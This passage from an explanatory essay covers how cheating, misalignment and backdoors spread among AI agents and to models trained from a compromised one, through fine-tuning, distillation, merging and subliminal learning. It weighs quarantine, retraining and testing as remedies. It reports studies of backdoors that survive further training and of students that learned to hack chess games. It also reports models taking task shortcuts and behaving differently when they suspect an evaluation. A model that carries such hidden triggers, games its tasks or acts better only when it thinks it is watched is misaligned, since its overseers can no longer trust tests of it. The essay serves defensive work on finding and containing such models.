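The table applies Vaid's rates to the earlier illustration, in which each agent spawns five others, a contaminated agent does 100 units of harm (H) and isolating an agent does 1 (C). The third column shows the smallest ratio of H to C that justifies isolating a direct descendant. The 2% rate comes from agents with no cheating neighbour, so it does not measure transmission. It is still a reasonable stand-in for a resistant model's rate, because Claude Opus 5.5's result of 0 in 84 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3.5%.

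| Situation | Rate | H/C needed for a direct descendant | Generations to isolate | Agents to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheating neighbour | 2% | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Cheat rejected by a reviewer | 34% | 2.9 | 4 | 780 |
| Unlabelled cheat by a neighbour | 44% | 2.3 | 5 | 3,905 |
| Acceptance reversed after an audit | 68% | 1.5 | 11 | 61 million |
| Accepted cheat | 94% | 1.06 | 74 | More than 10<sup>51</sup> |

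At the two highest rates, the rule again amounts to isolating every descendant.

Underestimating the rate does much more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a family stops at four generations, with 780 agents. An operator who assumes 2% isolates five of them. If the true rate is 94%, about 614 contaminated agents keep running and do about 61,400 units of harm. An operator who assumes 94% isolates all 780, which wastes about 774 units if the true rate is 2%. If these are the only two possible rates, the operator should isolate the whole family whenever the chance that the higher one is right exceeds about 1.3%.

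The operator can also measure the transmission rate by deliberately exposing agents, which health officials could not do to people with SARS. It can start copies of clean agents from checkpoints saved before the exposure, disconnect their outgoing tools, and show them the suspect file while they work on their real tasks. If the transmission rate were 34%, ten copies would all stay clean less than 2% of the time. At 94%, two copies would both stay clean about 0.4% of the time. The copies need to work on the same tasks as the exposed agents, because Vaid's networks show that a model can ignore a cheat on one problem and copy it on another.

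## Models trained from a compromised model

Clearing an agent's context removed most of the cheating habit in Vaid's experiments, but it can't help when the corruption is in the model's weights. A corrupted model can also pass its faults on to other models through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on new data, so the new model starts from the old one's weights. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.

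OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures like goblins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions also rose in responses that did not use the personality, and OpenAI later found many in the training data for GPT-5.5.

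OpenAI removed the personality and the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. When that model also tended to mention goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

The word "goblin" is easy to search for, but a search for it alone would have missed the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that OpenAI also found, and removing every mention of frogs would have deleted mostly legitimate ones. Filtering is much harder when the training data contains no visible sign of the trait.

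### Traits carried by unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of them. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals, up from 8.9% before training.

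More serious traits can pass the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences that contained neither names nor French. A student trained on those sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The student had learned part of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

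In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher so that it tried to win at chess by hacking the game. Students that learned from its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without this alteration. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the text alone.

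### Why close relatives are at greater risk

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common. In a simplified version of the argument, both start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. When the two models continue a list of numbers, their outputs differ by about *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix describing how each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*. The overlap between this change and *d* is

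*d*<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights in general, and some of those weights may produce the love of wolves. A student that starts from different weights responds differently to the same training, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The first tests across models were consistent with this explanation. Dubiński and colleagues note that in Cloud's experiments, a preference for owls did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found essentially no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

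But transfer turned out not to require a shared start. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used several versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted transfer when a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. The table shows the results for students trained on number lists, with increases in percentage points.

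| What teacher and student share | Runs with transfer | Median increase in those runs | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |

The effect on an unrelated student was usually tiny, but not always. Tang and colleagues often got their strongest results across models after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A developer would probably notice that damage and avoid it.

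Relatedness mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model had more effect than one built from the student's own base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how a bias can also reach students of different kinds when someone uses a biased model to select the pairs of better and worse answers for a training set.

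A model built on the same base as the compromised ancestor is clean if it didn't inherit the ancestor's altered weights or learn from its outputs. Among models trained on the ancestor's text, an operator should first isolate those built on the same base, and can restrict the others while testing them. Models trained on the ancestor's probabilities need the same caution whatever their base.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. When they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the effect was strongest when that set was moderate in size. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all of Pythia's weights, so LoRA alone can't explain the effect. Still, an operator can't assume that every student of a corrupted teacher has acquired the trait.

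### What a data filter misses

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teacher models to give harmful answers in medicine or sport, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. When students learned from text written by the teacher, another model first removed any misaligned answers. The table shows how often students based on Llama, an open-weight model, gave coherent but misaligned answers after training. For comparison, the rate was 83.3% for the teachers and 6.7% for the original model.

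| How the student learned | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Wrote its own text, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Filtering left most of the misalignment in place. Training on maths problems transferred much less of it, even with more than six times as many examples. A narrow, factual training set therefore seems to reduce the risk.

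The students that wrote their own text became badly misaligned even though the teacher wrote none of it. In a similar test on a Qwen model, Askin and colleagues removed the 15% to 20% of the student's own answers that failed the filter, and the result was about the same. They also had teachers supervise students on the standard written solutions to maths problems, and those students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

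To capture this kind of descent, a lineage record has to name every model that scored, ranked or selected the training data, as well as who wrote it. OpenAI's goblins similarly began with a reward.

Rewriting the data may not clean it either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the hidden signal, but Askin and colleagues cite others in which traits survived paraphrasing. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher had started a list with each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

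Tang and colleagues' results suggest that an operator who tests suspect data by training a small model on it could wrongly clear the data. When learning from probabilities, their smallest model picked up little from any larger Pythia teacher, although it passed its own preference to every larger Pythia student they tried, up to nearly 18 times its size. The test model should therefore be a copy of the model the operator is worried about.

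The student model also needs to be tested on a wide range of questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a trait related to its teacher's more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own trait. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss the change.

### Traits that survive more training

Many descendants of a corrupted model are made by fine-tuning it, which may weaken what they inherit. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) measured this by training backdoored models on unrelated maths and programming tasks. Two standard backdoors then worked less than 30% of the time, and in the larger models they often didn't work at all. A third, which the researchers designed to last, still worked 99% to 100% of the time, though its rate fell to 67% in one small model when the new training updated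 all the weights and left out data from the original task.

Other results lie between these extremes. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on news classification. The model classified news almost as accurately as one without the backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so its new owner would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored agents on the data that had corrupted them, minus the poisoned examples, and the agents improved at their tasks but kept the backdoor.

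Accidental faults may therefore fade over a few generations of fine-tuning, but an attacker who expects fine-tuning can plan for it. An operator who suspects a deliberate attack should not assume that distant descendants are safer.

If a developer merges a contaminated model with two clean ones built on the same base by averaging their weights, the merged model keeps only a third of the harmful change, which may or may not be enough to produce the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned training data with clean examples can even make the poisoned examples more effective. A merged model is exposed if any of its parents was contaminated, so the operator has to trace all of them.

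### Finding a model's relatives

A company's training records can show which of its models came from which, but public records are much less complete. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Only 67% had a model card, the page on which developers describe a model and its uses. The links between parent and child models come from labels attached to each model, so a descendant looks like an original if its developer leaves out the label.

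Laufer and colleagues found that models with recorded relatives almost always had model cards, while models without recorded relatives lacked them far more often. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The models furthest from the ancestor, which are the hardest to trace, may therefore also have the least useful descriptions.

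A recall might have to reach well beyond a model's direct children. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations, but only 18 were its direct children. Most of these were quantizations, which are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. If IBM had found a backdoor in the base model and warned only the owners of those 18, it would have missed the other 128 derivatives. These all descended from two of the children, so warning the owners of those two quickly might have prevented further copies, but it would not have recalled the existing ones.

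A model's weights can fill some gaps in the documentation. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model's weights tend to resemble its parent's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz et al., 2024) uses these resemblances to reconstruct family trees without documentation. Its method compares the weights of many models and looks for the tree that best fits the differences. The method also has to determine which of two similar models came first. One clue, from a separate study cited by Laufer and colleagues, is that models with larger weights overall tend to be higher in the tree.

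This method needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it to trace models that a company keeps private. It is also poorly suited to distillation. If a student and its teacher have different bases, there is no reason to expect their weights to be similar, even if the student learned everything from the teacher's text. If they have the same base, their weights will show that they are related but may not show that one taught the other. An operator therefore most needs written records for descendants that inherited through training data.

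### Retraining, removal or testing

Once operators have found the descendants, the most reliable remedy is to discard them and retrain from a checkpoint that predates the contamination. Retraining may still reintroduce the trait if it reuses data that the ancestor wrote or scored.

Retraining also repeats all the work done since the checkpoint, which for a large model can mean months of delay. OpenAI did not say how much time or money retraining GPT-5.5 would have taken, but it evidently decided that the goblins did not justify it.

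Removing the trait by further training takes much less work. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers to one type of request on one topic, drawn from a dataset with 4,100 training prompts for each pairing of request type and topic. In most cases misaligned answers fell to nearly zero, even when the good answers concerned a different topic and task from the bad ones. Training with a well-behaved teacher also brought misalignment close to the original model's level.

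This is encouraging for general bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues suggest that the treatment worked so well because their models had already been through extensive safety training, which the misalignment had only partly displaced. Their models also misbehaved openly, so it was easy to see whether the treatment had worked. The removal of a backdoor is harder to check, because a model may behave perfectly afterwards either because the backdoor has gone or because nobody has used the trigger.

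Suppose retraining costs 50 units, while removing the trait costs 2 and leaves a 20% chance that it survives. If a surviving trait would do *H* units of harm, removal has an expected loss of 2 + 0.2*H*, so it is the better choice when *H* is below 240. Removal would probably be enough for a model that suggests recipes. For one that manages a company's servers, the potential harm could be large enough to justify retraining.

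The remaining option is to test a descendant and release it from quarantine if it passes. This can avoid needlessly retraining a healthy model, but it can also release a compromised one if the test misses the problem. Testing was arguably the missing step when OpenAI shut down Internal Model 1's derivatives because of their descent.

### Why a passed test may mean little

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned models through three later stages of training. At every stage, the models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and on prompts without the trigger they produced the harmful output at most 0.06% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues' student model would also have seemed clean in tests that used only male names.

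A test can also miss a trait if its instructions differ from those used in training. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a standing instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that instruction and in 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. A release test should therefore use the standing instructions from training as well as those the model will have after release.

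A capable model may also work out that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this need not change what a model does, but Anthropic's own audit of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights the 43% figure and objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

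One small experiment suggests a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the added line was far more obvious than the hints in most tests.

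These rates show how much less a passed test could tell the operator if the model knows about the tests. Suppose a descendant has a 30% chance of contamination, a contaminated model misbehaves at the measured rates, and a clean one never does. If the model did not know about the tests, ten independent tests without misbehaviour would lower the chance of contamination to about 0.7%. That is low enough to release the descendant when C/H is 1%, by the same calculation as for the COVID-19 tests. If the model did know, the chance would still be about 17%, and the operator would need 52 clean tests to get it below 1%.

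Even 52 might not be enough, since a model that recognises tests may pass any number of them. Replaying real work with the outgoing tools disconnected helps, because such tasks are harder to tell from normal use. The operator can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test, and give less weight to runs where those signs appear. If they appear in nearly every run, the operator has learned little about how the model behaves at work, and must decide mainly on the basis of its ancestry and how much harm it could do.
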